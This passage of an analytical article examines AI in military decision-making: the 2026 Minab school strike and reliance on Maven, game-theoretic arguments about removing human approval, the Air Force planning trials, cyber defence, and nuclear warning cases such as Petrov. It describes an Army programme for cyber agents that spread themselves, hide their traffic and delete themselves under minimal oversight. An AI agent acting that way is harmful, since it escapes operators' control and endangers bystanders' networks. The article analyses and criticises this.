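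A review might not have saved the school. The specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. They would have had good reason to check public maps and recent pictures of the area around the base, and the school was easy to find on them. But one specialist could not have done this for 1,000 targets in a few days, and even ten would have had to choose which targets to examine.

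Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target in an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Centcom did review its targets before the war, but nobody has established publicly whether it asked for vetting.

### The morning of 28 February

Saturday is a school day in Iran. News of bombs falling on Tehran reached the school after about 9:40 a.m., and the staff phoned parents to ask them to fetch their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools would close.

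The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, and a satellite image taken around 15 minutes earlier shows no damage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Abdollah Karyanipak, a father of two pupils, said the school called him at about 11:10 and that he was waiting at the door after 11:20 when a missile struck. One of these times must be wrong, unless the school was hit more than once. Either way, many of the children were still waiting for their parents when the school was hit.

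Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times. Just Security, a law and policy journal, counts three missiles on the compound, and the Associated Press (AP) could not verify how many hit the school itself. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that satellite images showed at least seven explosions across the whole site, along a line of about 325 metres. The attack therefore covered the base as well as the school, which fits the account of a planned strike on a list of coordinates.

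The number of dead is still in dispute:

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as AP reported | 168 | not given separately |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported | 182 | 168 |
| The prosecutor in Minab, 9 April | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, a research group in London | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |

United Nations investigators cited the prosecutor's count, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) breaks the count down into 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Many reports nevertheless call the school a girls' school. Airwars reached its minimum independently by identifying 157 people by name from public information.

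These two counts deserve the most trust. They differ by only one death at the lower end, and an Iranian prosecutor had no obvious reason to report a lower toll than state media had. The figure of 168 children is probably a mistaken version of the early total. Some reports from the first weeks gave figures as high as 175.

### Old records, misplaced trust and haste

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. They said analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had missed, or failed to record, public information about the school. Officials quoted by The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, told Military Times that it looked like a strike on the coordinates somebody had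 supplied.

Later evidence supports the view that the mistake originated with people, who classified the site and failed to reclassify it. Nobody has produced evidence that software found the school and mistook it for a base. In Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. This inaccuracy, which critics often mention, matters for tasks such as finding a truck in a drone video, but it seems to have played no part in this mistake because the Minab compound was already on file.

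But human errors can still go uncaught because of how people use a machine. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing indicated its software had failed.

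Palantir may be right about its contract, but the product may still have misled military staff. Staff who thought Maven made a check that it did not make could have been reassured when no warning appeared. Two people familiar with the contracts said that military staff often understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. The Pentagon and Palantir could both have told users plainly which checks Maven did not make.

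This explanation, that staff assumed the software would warn them, is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders were bypassing warnings from a target platform. The accounts may concern different programs or different people, since a commander can override an alert that a junior analyst never sees. The inquiry's full report might settle this. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because better warnings would help staff who had none but not commanders who ignored the ones they had.

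Commanders might have ignored the warnings because they were in a hurry. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets carried a warning and each took three hours to check. Fifty analysts working 12 hours a day could have finished in a single day. If commanders could not wait that long, they could have struck the other 800 targets first. These numbers are invented, but a delay of about a day would have done little harm in a war whose starting date the United States helped to choose. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that forces under attack may have no time to plan, but "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing".

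The entry stayed wrong for six years when nobody was in a hurry, so haste cannot explain why it went uncorrected. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said targeting had become a moribund career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Military experts agree that planners would have removed a known school from the list, so the strike would not have happened without the outdated record. The rush and the trust in software then disabled the checks that might have found the error.

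Multiple reviews gave little protection. Officials interviewed by Bloomberg said confidence in the military classification stayed high from one stage to the next. Analysts, lawyers and commanders do not provide independent checks when they all read the same entry. If that entry wrongly lists a site as a naval base, a lawyer asked whether it is lawful to attack a naval base will still correctly say yes.

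AI also made an attack of this size easier to prepare. Work on target lists that had once taken staff hours took several minutes in Maven. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon expanded its planning but cut back on checking. If one target in 200 is out of date, a staff that can prepare 100 targets will probably hit at most one outdated target, while a staff that prepares 1,000 will hit about five, unless its checking grows as fast as its planning.

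### An inquiry without a published report

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Centcom, was meant to replace the third stage.

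That general submitted findings to Centcom in April. Centcom has held them since, and the official said that the failures went back years and needed further study. Meanwhile, it let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, though American commanders were still attacking Iran and could have used the lessons. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

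In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Cooper linked the damage to an American attack. But President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the United States had carried out the strike, and later that an American mistake was possible. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until after the elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. On 26 and 27 November, O'Connor and ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still published nothing. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what happened.

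Almost everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation. The military also has an interest in blaming software, and Palantir in blaming data. The evidence of the wall, the playground and the school's website does not depend on what these officials say.

In September 2026, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding and also covers a strike in the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people.

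"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. An outdated entry that nobody had questioned would look like negligence at most. The mission's harsher judgement is easier to defend if CNN's sources are right that commanders saw warnings and went ahead. In November a Tehran court held the first hearing in the victims' families' civil claim for compensation from the United States.

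### Using AI to check targets

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it is not an admission that the old version was faulty. Some targeting experts want software to compare target entries with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. Albergotti points out that the military already had programs that compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but reviewers used them only when they had noticed something odd, so a confident reviewer would never run them.

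The main attraction of software is that it can look at every target and leave people with a short list. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets have become schools or clinics. A program finds nine of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. If each target takes three hours to examine, 15 analysts could get through the 59 flagged targets in one 12-hour day, whereas checking all 1,000 would take them nearly 17 days.

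Most of the flags would be false alarms, and commanders under pressure might learn to dismiss them. A warning that a commander can click past cannot block a strike, just as Knight Capital's unconnected account limit could not block trades. It would be safer for the system to hold a flagged target until a named person has examined the evidence and cleared the target.

The program would also need sources outside the target database, or it would compare the old entry with itself and find nothing wrong. The analyst's note and the school's website were independent of that entry. An enemy could falsify public information, for example by marking a barracks as a school on an online map, so a person would still have to judge each conflict between the sources.

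An article in War on the Rocks proposes a more ambitious version, in which AI acts as a "red team" that argues against each proposed strike on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The article accepts that the software may determine which options a commander sees, that people may trust its approval too readily, and that questioning its reasoning could use up the time it saves. In the example above, reviewers who treated every unflagged target as safe would miss the tenth school. The article says the design must address these problems but doesn't consider them reasons to give up the idea. Nobody has yet published a test of whether such a system catches more mistakes than it hides.

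Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Congress can also ask for these features. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, and that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. The Minab case supports their point about approval, because several people approved that target. Speed caused harm at an earlier stage, when commanders skipped the checks that might have turned up the analyst's note.

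## Whether the side with slower human judgement loses

American commanders rushed preparations for the Iran war even though the United States had helped to choose its starting date. Many officials think an equally well-armed enemy would not let the United States choose when a war starts. They argue that a country that waits for a person to approve each attack will lose to one that doesn't. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

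### The argument from competition

The full argument has four steps:

1. The side that decides faster wins.
2. Once machines do the rest of the work, human approval is the slowest part of each decision.
3. A rival will remove the approval step.
4. Everyone else must therefore remove it too, or lose.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an online security magazine, defends the second step. It argues that software can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing but cannot make a person decide much faster, so the person limits the speed of the whole cycle. The writer applies this only to contests where the gap in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive, and would keep people in charge of most planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, raised the same worry about war at machine speed, asking "at what point is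 the human an impediment?" (quoted in Hot Air's *Coming soon to a battlefield*, 2019).

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that people can make a fast system worse even if their judgement is better than the machine's. Each delay leaves the next decision more out of date, and large numbers of drones and sensors stop being coordinated. Overloaded officers then look for shortcuts. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each bundle contains, accept them without scrutiny, or change the system's settings so that it handles more decisions by itself. A person is still formally in the loop, but the machine makes most of the choices. Hill and Gerras mention the 20-second checks in Gaza as an example, but it is a poor one because those officers had no duty to check more and the army could have allowed more time.

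The third step is a forecast about other countries, and the evidence for it is thin. About ten years ago, in remarks reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon official and later secretary of the Air Force, said he did not expect all of America's adversaries to be as careful about killing innocent civilians, and that those who worried less would decide more quickly. But the Chinese government has repeatedly said that AI should not replace people in battlefield decisions. It may not mean this, though nobody has shown that it has decided otherwise.

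The United States has given its rivals a reason to make the same forecast. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that under the new text, the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, but a Chinese planner who wanted to remove human approval could still quote the first passage as proof that the Americans were about to do so. Both sides could end up removing human approval mainly because each expected the other to.

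### A game with two players

A simple game with invented numbers shows how the fourth step could follow from the others. Suppose that countries A and B compete for a prize worth 100 points. If they decide equally fast, each can expect 50 points. A country that removes human approval while its rival keeps it gains 20 points from the rival by acting faster. But for each country that removes approval, both countries lose 15 points each to the accidents that result, such as attacks on the wrong target.

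If only A removes approval, A gets 50 + 20 − 15 = 55 points and B gets 50 − 20 − 15 = 15. If both remove it, neither is faster, but both suffer from two sets of accidents, so each gets 50 − 15 − 15 = 20. The table gives A's points first and then B's:

| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 50, 50 | 15, 55 |
| **A removes approval** | 55, 15 | 20, 20 |

A scores higher by removing approval, whether B keeps it (55 points instead of 50) or removes it (20 instead of 15). B faces the same choice, so both remove approval and get 20 points each, when they could have had 50 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The trading race is similar, since every firm pays for faster equipment and none stays ahead.

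Whatever B does, A's gain is

*speed advantage − accident cost to A = 20 − 15 = 5 points.*

A country lowers its score by removing approval if the speed advantage is below 15 points. With an advantage of 10, a country that removed approval alone would get 45 points instead of 50. If its rival had already removed approval, it would get 20 points by doing the same, compared with 25 for keeping approval. Both countries would therefore keep approval without a treaty.

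A country also ignores most of the harm it does. When A removes approval, B loses 35 points, 20 of them to A's speed and 15 to A's accidents. If A had to compensate B for the accidents, A would lose 30 points to them instead of 15 and would no longer gain by removing approval. But nobody can make an enemy pay compensation during a war.

Restraint is easier if the countries face the same choice every year and can see what the other has done. Suppose B keeps human approval until A removes it, and then removes its own for good. If A removes approval, it gains 5 points in the first year and loses 30 every year after. Removing it would be worth it only if A valued each year less than a seventh as much as the one before.

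However, B may not be able to see what A has done. According to Breaking Defense (2017), Work pointed out that observers can guess the capabilities of a new Russian tank by watching it on parade, but can't judge an enemy's AI until they face it in battle. A country might therefore learn only during a war that the enemy's AI is better than its own. A country could also remove an approval step by changing its software, with no outward sign. And a single war could be so decisive that the loser has no chance to respond afterwards.

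### The Air Force's planning trials

The game's premise is that removing human approval brings a large advantage. The best-documented trials of speed are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and an Air Force team had a week or two to write software that proposes plans, and the Air Force compared the software's proposals with those of military staff. In the first trial, in 2025, the Air Force claimed that software made planning seven times as fast. The colonel in charge told Breaking Defense that the machines made errors at about the same rate as people.

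The next two trials produced more detailed figures:

| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons for given targets | Plan operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and online |
| Time taken by staff | 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds for ten plans | Under a minute |
| Workable plans, staff | About as many as the software | 48% |
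| Workable plans, software | About as many as the staff | 97% for the best tool |

*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) calculated that the software in DASH 2 was 400 times as fast per plan as humans. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at only 16 times, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). The two figures may measure different things, since a tool can be much faster at producing a long list than at producing one recommendation.

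Officials also disagreed about the quality of the software's plans. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software was about as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, said that not all of its plans would have worked. He gave The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* the example of an infrared-guided weapon proposed for cloudy weather. An inexperienced reviewer could easily overlook such an error. Both accounts may be right, because the staff also made mistakes.

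Human checking greatly reduces the software's speed advantage. In one DASH 2 tool, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. An officer who needed two minutes to check each one, and stopped at the first that worked, would take about three minutes on average. That is roughly five times as fast as the staff's 16 minutes, which is a useful gain but far less than 400 times. The Department of War added that a single adjustment would have raised the tool's accuracy to more than 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, the officer would save another 38 seconds, whereas making the software instant would save only eight.

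Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent two minutes on each solution would need about ten hours to read those for one problem, so the tools ranked them. An officer who reads only the top three relies on the software to have rejected the rest correctly.

DASH 3 produced the most striking result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, gives figures of 97 per cent for the best of several tools and 48 per cent for the staff in general. It would have been fairer to compare the best tool with the best staff, or the average of each.

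Ohlund explained other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the staff unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the human staff forgot or misremembered much of what they read. The company with the best tool had converted all the documents into a form its software could read. In a real war somebody would have to do that too, and the data might change in the meantime. The simulation could not include weather properly, so the organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

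None of the tools was ready for operational use. They also performed only one of the 13 steps the Air Force identifies in making a plan it can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making one instant would cut planning time by less than 8 per cent. The published results are assessors' judgements of the plans' quality, so they do not show that the faster side would have won a battle.

The Air Force has since reported faster decisions in a 2026 trial called MASH (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). In another DASH trial, researchers collected data on the crew's workload. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* quotes the researcher in charge, who said that a well-designed combination of people and machines frees the operators' attention. If so, software could improve human judgement by leaving people more time for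 it.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a tool for actual commands. It is meant to shorten the time between receiving intelligence and offering commanders their options, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports that the goal is to produce new target options "within seconds". The Pentagon said that the tool would not select or strike targets by itself. The goal concerns the software's speed and does not measure how well commanders choose among the options.

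Such tools can still add to the pressure on human approval. Suppose that staff take 16 minutes to prepare options and a commander takes ten to choose, which is 38 per cent of the total time. If software prepares the options in eight seconds, the commander's share rises to almost 99 per cent. Anyone who wants to save more time will then try to shorten the commander's decision.

### Dogfights and jammed drones

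Reaction speed matters more in a close fight between two aircraft. On 2 May 2024 Kendall, then Air Force secretary, flew in an F-16 modified so that AI could control it. It fought mock engagements against another F-16 whose pilot had 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience. Each tried to get into position to launch a missile. Kendall described the contest as roughly even, according to Defense One (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that three versions of the AI flew in some 10 to 12 situations.

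This is a small number. If there had been 12 separate fights and each side had won six, the AI's true chance of winning could have been anywhere from about 21 to 79 per cent. The test also measured only manoeuvring within visual range. The AI did not have to work out whether the other aircraft was hostile, which was the difficult part for the crews of the Patriots and the Vincennes.

In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling another modified F-16 in tests over Florida. The tests were meant to develop combat AI on a group of such aircraft, so the announcement is evidence of investment but little evidence of who would win. Kendall said the same month that machines can sometimes outperform human operators (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

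If AI becomes the better pilot, that is a reason to let it fly the aircraft, and nobody could approve each turn in a dogfight anyway. But a person could still decide beforehand whether to attack, often while the other aircraft is too far away for a quick turn to matter.

In the war in Ukraine, jamming has become another reason for drones to act without human approval. It can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, and some drones can then finish an attack by themselves. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a truck, and the link fails when the drone is 600 metres away and flying at 30 metres a second. If an ambulance stops beside the truck in the 20 seconds before the drone arrives, the operator cannot call off the attack, however quickly they react.

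A drone of this kind therefore gives its owner an advantage, but that advantage is not evidence that people decide too slowly. It also differs from a drone that loses its link and then searches for its own target, which nobody has approved. An owner might accept the first kind, reject the second, and still destroy most of the trucks.

### When a fast decision is worth having

The first reply to the competition argument is that speed helps only where it changes the result. Suppose a drone finds a mobile missile launcher, a commander needs 10 minutes to approve an attack, and a missile needs 50 minutes to reach it. If the launcher stays for three hours, the attack succeeds with or without the approval step. If it leaves after half an hour, the missile arrives too late either way. The approval step changes the result only if the launcher leaves between 50 and 60 minutes after the drone finds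 it.

If the launcher's crew learns how long the other side takes, it can exploit this by routinely leaving after 55 minutes. A ten-minute delay that seldom mattered before the war could then matter every time. The average effect of the approval step in peacetime exercises could therefore understate its effect in war. But the commander could also make up for the delay by using a missile launched from closer by, or by approving attacks on launchers in a particular area before a drone has found one.

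Speed matters most when an enemy weapon is already on its way, because an air defence crew cannot make up lost time elsewhere. The same reason for skipping human approval does not apply to strikes on buildings that will still be there a week later.

A second reply is that machines working from bad data reach the wrong answer sooner. The outdated entry for the school in Minab would have misled a faster system just as it misled the people who reviewed it. But a rival whose machines decide badly might still win by deciding often. Suppose that one side makes ten decisions an hour and gets nine right, while the other makes 40 and gets only 20 right. Each right decision is worth one point. The result depends on the cost of a mistake:

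| Cost of each mistake | Slower, more accurate side | Faster, less accurate side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 8.75 | 15 |
| 0.5 points | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1 point | 8 | 0 |
| 2 points | 7 | −20 |

The faster side is ahead as long as each mistake loses it less than about 0.58 points. It may well win if its mistakes only waste cheap drones, but it will soon fall behind if they destroy its own aircraft or bring another country into the war.

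The people harmed by a mistake may belong to neither side. Civilian deaths do not necessarily weaken an attacker's position in the contest, so an indifferent attacker can treat them as minor mistakes. Kendall's worry about less careful enemies is most plausible here. A country could decide that some attacks are wrong even if restraint puts it at a disadvantage, and the argument that it must remove human approval leaves out that possibility.

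### Better predictions and human judgement

AI may also make human judgement more valuable. A paper published by Brookings (2020), an American research institute, distinguishes prediction from judgement. A machine might predict that a vehicle is a missile launcher, but somebody still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk to the people nearby. Machines may be able to replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful. The paper argues that this is rare in war, where problems are ambiguous and reliable data are sparse, and that AI would therefore increase the need for people to decide which data to collect, which predictions to make and what to do about them. Even junior soldiers would need to understand local conditions and politics.

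DASH 3 does not refute this, because people had done much of the judging before the machines started. The organisers supplied the commander's intentions and the data on each weapon in advance, then used the machines to produce plans that fitted them.

In practice, though, a prediction can determine the judgement. Johnson (2022), writing about the automation of the OODA loop, expects the line between prediction and judgement to blur increasingly. A program that ranks targets has to assign weights to military value and danger to civilians. If a commander has two minutes and sees only the top three targets, whoever chose those weights has made part of the decision. Hill and Gerras add that in an intense war people may not have time to use their judgement, however good it is.

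The writer in The Cipher Brief argues that there is little point in having a human reviewer unless the reviewer repeats the machine's work, which would leave little point in using the machine. But people can often check an answer without working it out again. An expert may need only a moment to notice that an infrared weapon is unsuitable under cloud, although the staff took several minutes to find the best weapon. The writer accepts that reviewers still catch errors that AI misses, but thinks such errors are becoming rarer. If so, reviewers will also get less practice at finding them.

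A commander can set limits on a weapon's area, duration and targets beforehand, which takes no time during an attack. These limits work better over an empty stretch of sea than in a city, where more unforeseen things can happen.

### What restraint may be worth to allies

A country that keeps human approval may find it easier to keep its allies. Allies might refuse to share intelligence or lend bases if its weapons attack without human approval, especially if the accidents would happen on their territory. In the two-player game, suppose that a country that removes approval loses ten points' worth of such help. Its gain from removing approval is then 20 − 15 − 10 = −5 points, so it does better to keep approval whatever its rival does.

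However, allies may not all react this way. A small country within range of enemy missiles may prefer the partner whose defences fire first. Allies might also object to automatic attacks but welcome automatic defence, in which case their reaction would depend on the weapon. The DASH 3 trial included Canadian and British staff, and a Canadian participant said that nobody could win the next conflict alone. But people made the final decisions in that trial, so it does not show how either ally would respond if people stopped making them.

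The game also treats the choice as all or nothing. A country could instead remove human approval for shooting down missiles, where the speed advantage is large, and keep it for attacks on buildings, where the advantage is small. It would then gain most of the benefit of speed and avoid many of the accidents.

### Cyber defence

Cyber defence is the strongest case for letting machines act without approval. When somebody publishes a flaw in a program, attackers try to use it before defenders repair it. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between publication and the first known attack. The average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's researchers expected it to fall below an hour later in 2026 and below a minute by 2028.

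Suppose AI writes a repair immediately and a human review takes an hour, most of it spent waiting for the reviewer. When attackers needed a month, the review used 1/720 of the available time. When they need a day, it uses 1/24, and when they need an hour, all of it. The writer concludes that in some operations the review has become "the step that ensures we lose".

The number of repairs is also growing. According to the same article, Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its AI had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. If each repair took an hour to review, one person would need over 12 working weeks to review them all.

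These figures do not apply to every network, because most organisations will be attacked some time after the first known attack on a flaw. The times for an hour and a minute were forecasts. An organisation could also shorten the hour without giving up the review, for example by having someone on duty at night.

Defenders have a better reason to accept automation: they can undo many of its mistakes. If a program wrongly disconnects a computer, staff can reconnect it. In the two-player game, reducing the loss from accidents from 15 points to 2 gives a country 68 points if it alone removes approval. If both countries remove it, each gets 46, almost as many as the 50 each would get if both kept it, so the race would do little damage.

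A faulty automatic repair could stop thousands of computers at once, including those in a hospital. Knight Capital's staff turned one bad server into eight with a hasty repair, and a program could do the same faster. It would be sensible to install each automatic repair on a few machines first, and to require human approval for any action that staff could not easily reverse. The program could then handle urgent but minor decisions, while people make those where a mistake would do serious harm.

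The same reasoning does not justify automatic attacks on other people's networks. The Intercept discovered from documents for contractors that the US Army is seeking AI agents to carry out such attacks under a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Help Net Security quotes the requirement that the software "must operate with minimal human oversight". Operators can set an agent's targets and the conditions under which it attacks. In one scenario, the agent starts on a laptop, finds other devices on the network by itself, and runs copies of itself on them.

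Speed is only part of the reason the programme leaves people out. The agents are supposed to avoid detection by sending as few messages as possible and hiding those they send. An operator who receives no messages cannot tell that an agent has gone to the wrong place. Experts warned that agents might pass through the network of a water company or a small business on their way to the target. The agents are also meant to delete themselves afterwards, which could make it harder to find out what went wrong. It is unclear whether the programme has produced a working tool. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent unintended damage.

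## Nuclear warning and escalation between automated systems

Staff can often undo a cyber defence program's mistake, but nobody can reverse an American nuclear launch order, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Only the president can give that order, and might have less than ten minutes to decide during a Russian attack. A person makes the decision, but relies on information from sensors and computers.

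### Half an hour from launch to impact

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country that detects an attack fires its land-based missiles before the enemy's warheads can destroy them in their silos. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out how the United States would spend the time:

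| Minutes after the Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | A commander explains the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president chooses, the Pentagon sends the order and crews verify it |
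| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

Blair's schedule leaves the president about seven minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates two or three at best. The time left depends on how long the earlier steps take, and nobody has timed them in a real attack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the American warning system looks for evidence from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. This protects against a fault in one kind of sensor. But in Blair's schedule, the radar evidence arrives while the president is deliberating. If it came at minute 15, a president who waited for it would have two minutes left.

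The schedule does not work for missiles that arrive in 15 minutes. The last land-based missile leaves about ten minutes after the president's decision, so the president would have to decide by minute five, possibly before anyone had called.

The deadline exists mainly to save the land-based missiles. American submarines might survive an attack and could fire later, so a president can decide to wait. Supporters of launch on warning argue that having both a quick and a delayed option helps deter an attack, and that a president today is unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Critics reply that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. They point to several false warnings during the Cold War, according to the Congressional Research Service.

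### Stanislav Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, a new Soviet satellite warning system. Three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that year. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded, and Oko reported with high confidence that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more.

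Petrov had orders to pass such a warning up the chain of command. After several minutes he judged it false. His training had led him to expect a massive attack, so five missiles seemed far too few. He did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars showed no missiles. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017) reports that he also checked for a computer malfunction. He could not be sure until about 23 minutes later, when nothing had hit. Investigators eventually found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches.

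The lack of radar detections was at first his weakest reason, because the radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon and would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. RFE/RL reports that they still showed nothing some minutes later, which was better evidence.

Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false or did not contact them. Either way, an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. His superiors might also have doubted a five-missile attack, so nobody can say that his decision alone prevented a nuclear war. But he spared them from having to judge a warning that the duty officer had endorsed.

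Petrov was right to consider how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a system never misses an attack but gives one convincing false alarm every ten years, or on about 0.027 per cent of days. Then

*chance that an alarm is real = chance of attack that day ÷ (chance of attack + chance of a false alarm).*

If the chance of an attack is one in 100,000 on any day, only about 3.5 per cent of alarms are real. If a crisis raises the daily chance to one in 1,000, nearly 80 per cent are real. People therefore have much more reason to believe an alarm during a crisis, which makes a false alarm especially dangerous at that time.

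Petrov's case is good evidence that a person can use knowledge a program lacks, here about how a sensible enemy would attack, but weaker evidence that people in general judge alarms well. Another officer might have followed orders, and the Patriots and the Vincennes had human operators too. A program with a rule to ignore alarms showing fewer than 50 missiles would also have rejected this one, though an enemy who learned of the rule could have evaded it by firing 49.

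The United States also had false alarms. In 1960 a warning radar identified the rising moon as a Soviet missile, according to the AI Incident Database. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how officers at command centres outside NORAD, the North American air defence command, see direct data from some of the sensors on one set of displays and NORAD's analysis of data from all of them on another. If an attack by submarine missiles appears only in the analysis, even an officer less sceptical than Petrov has reason to suspect an error in it.

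Staff can also make mistakes while sending orders. Blair knew of an exercise in which US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

### Arranging retaliation in advance

A government that fears an attack on its leaders could instead arrange for officers or a machine to retaliate if the leaders die. The leaders would then have less reason to act on an uncertain warning, because the enemy could not escape retaliation by killing them.

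The conditions for automatic retaliation might be met by accident. Suppose a machine fires if its sensors register huge shocks in the ground and it loses all contact with the capital. A severe earthquake could cause both, and the loss of contact would also prevent leaders from overruling the machine. Requiring these two conditions is therefore much less safe than requiring two independent ones.

A government may also want its enemies to believe that it has such a machine. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. Less human control would help to deter a deliberate attack but make an accident harder to stop.

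### How a flash war could start

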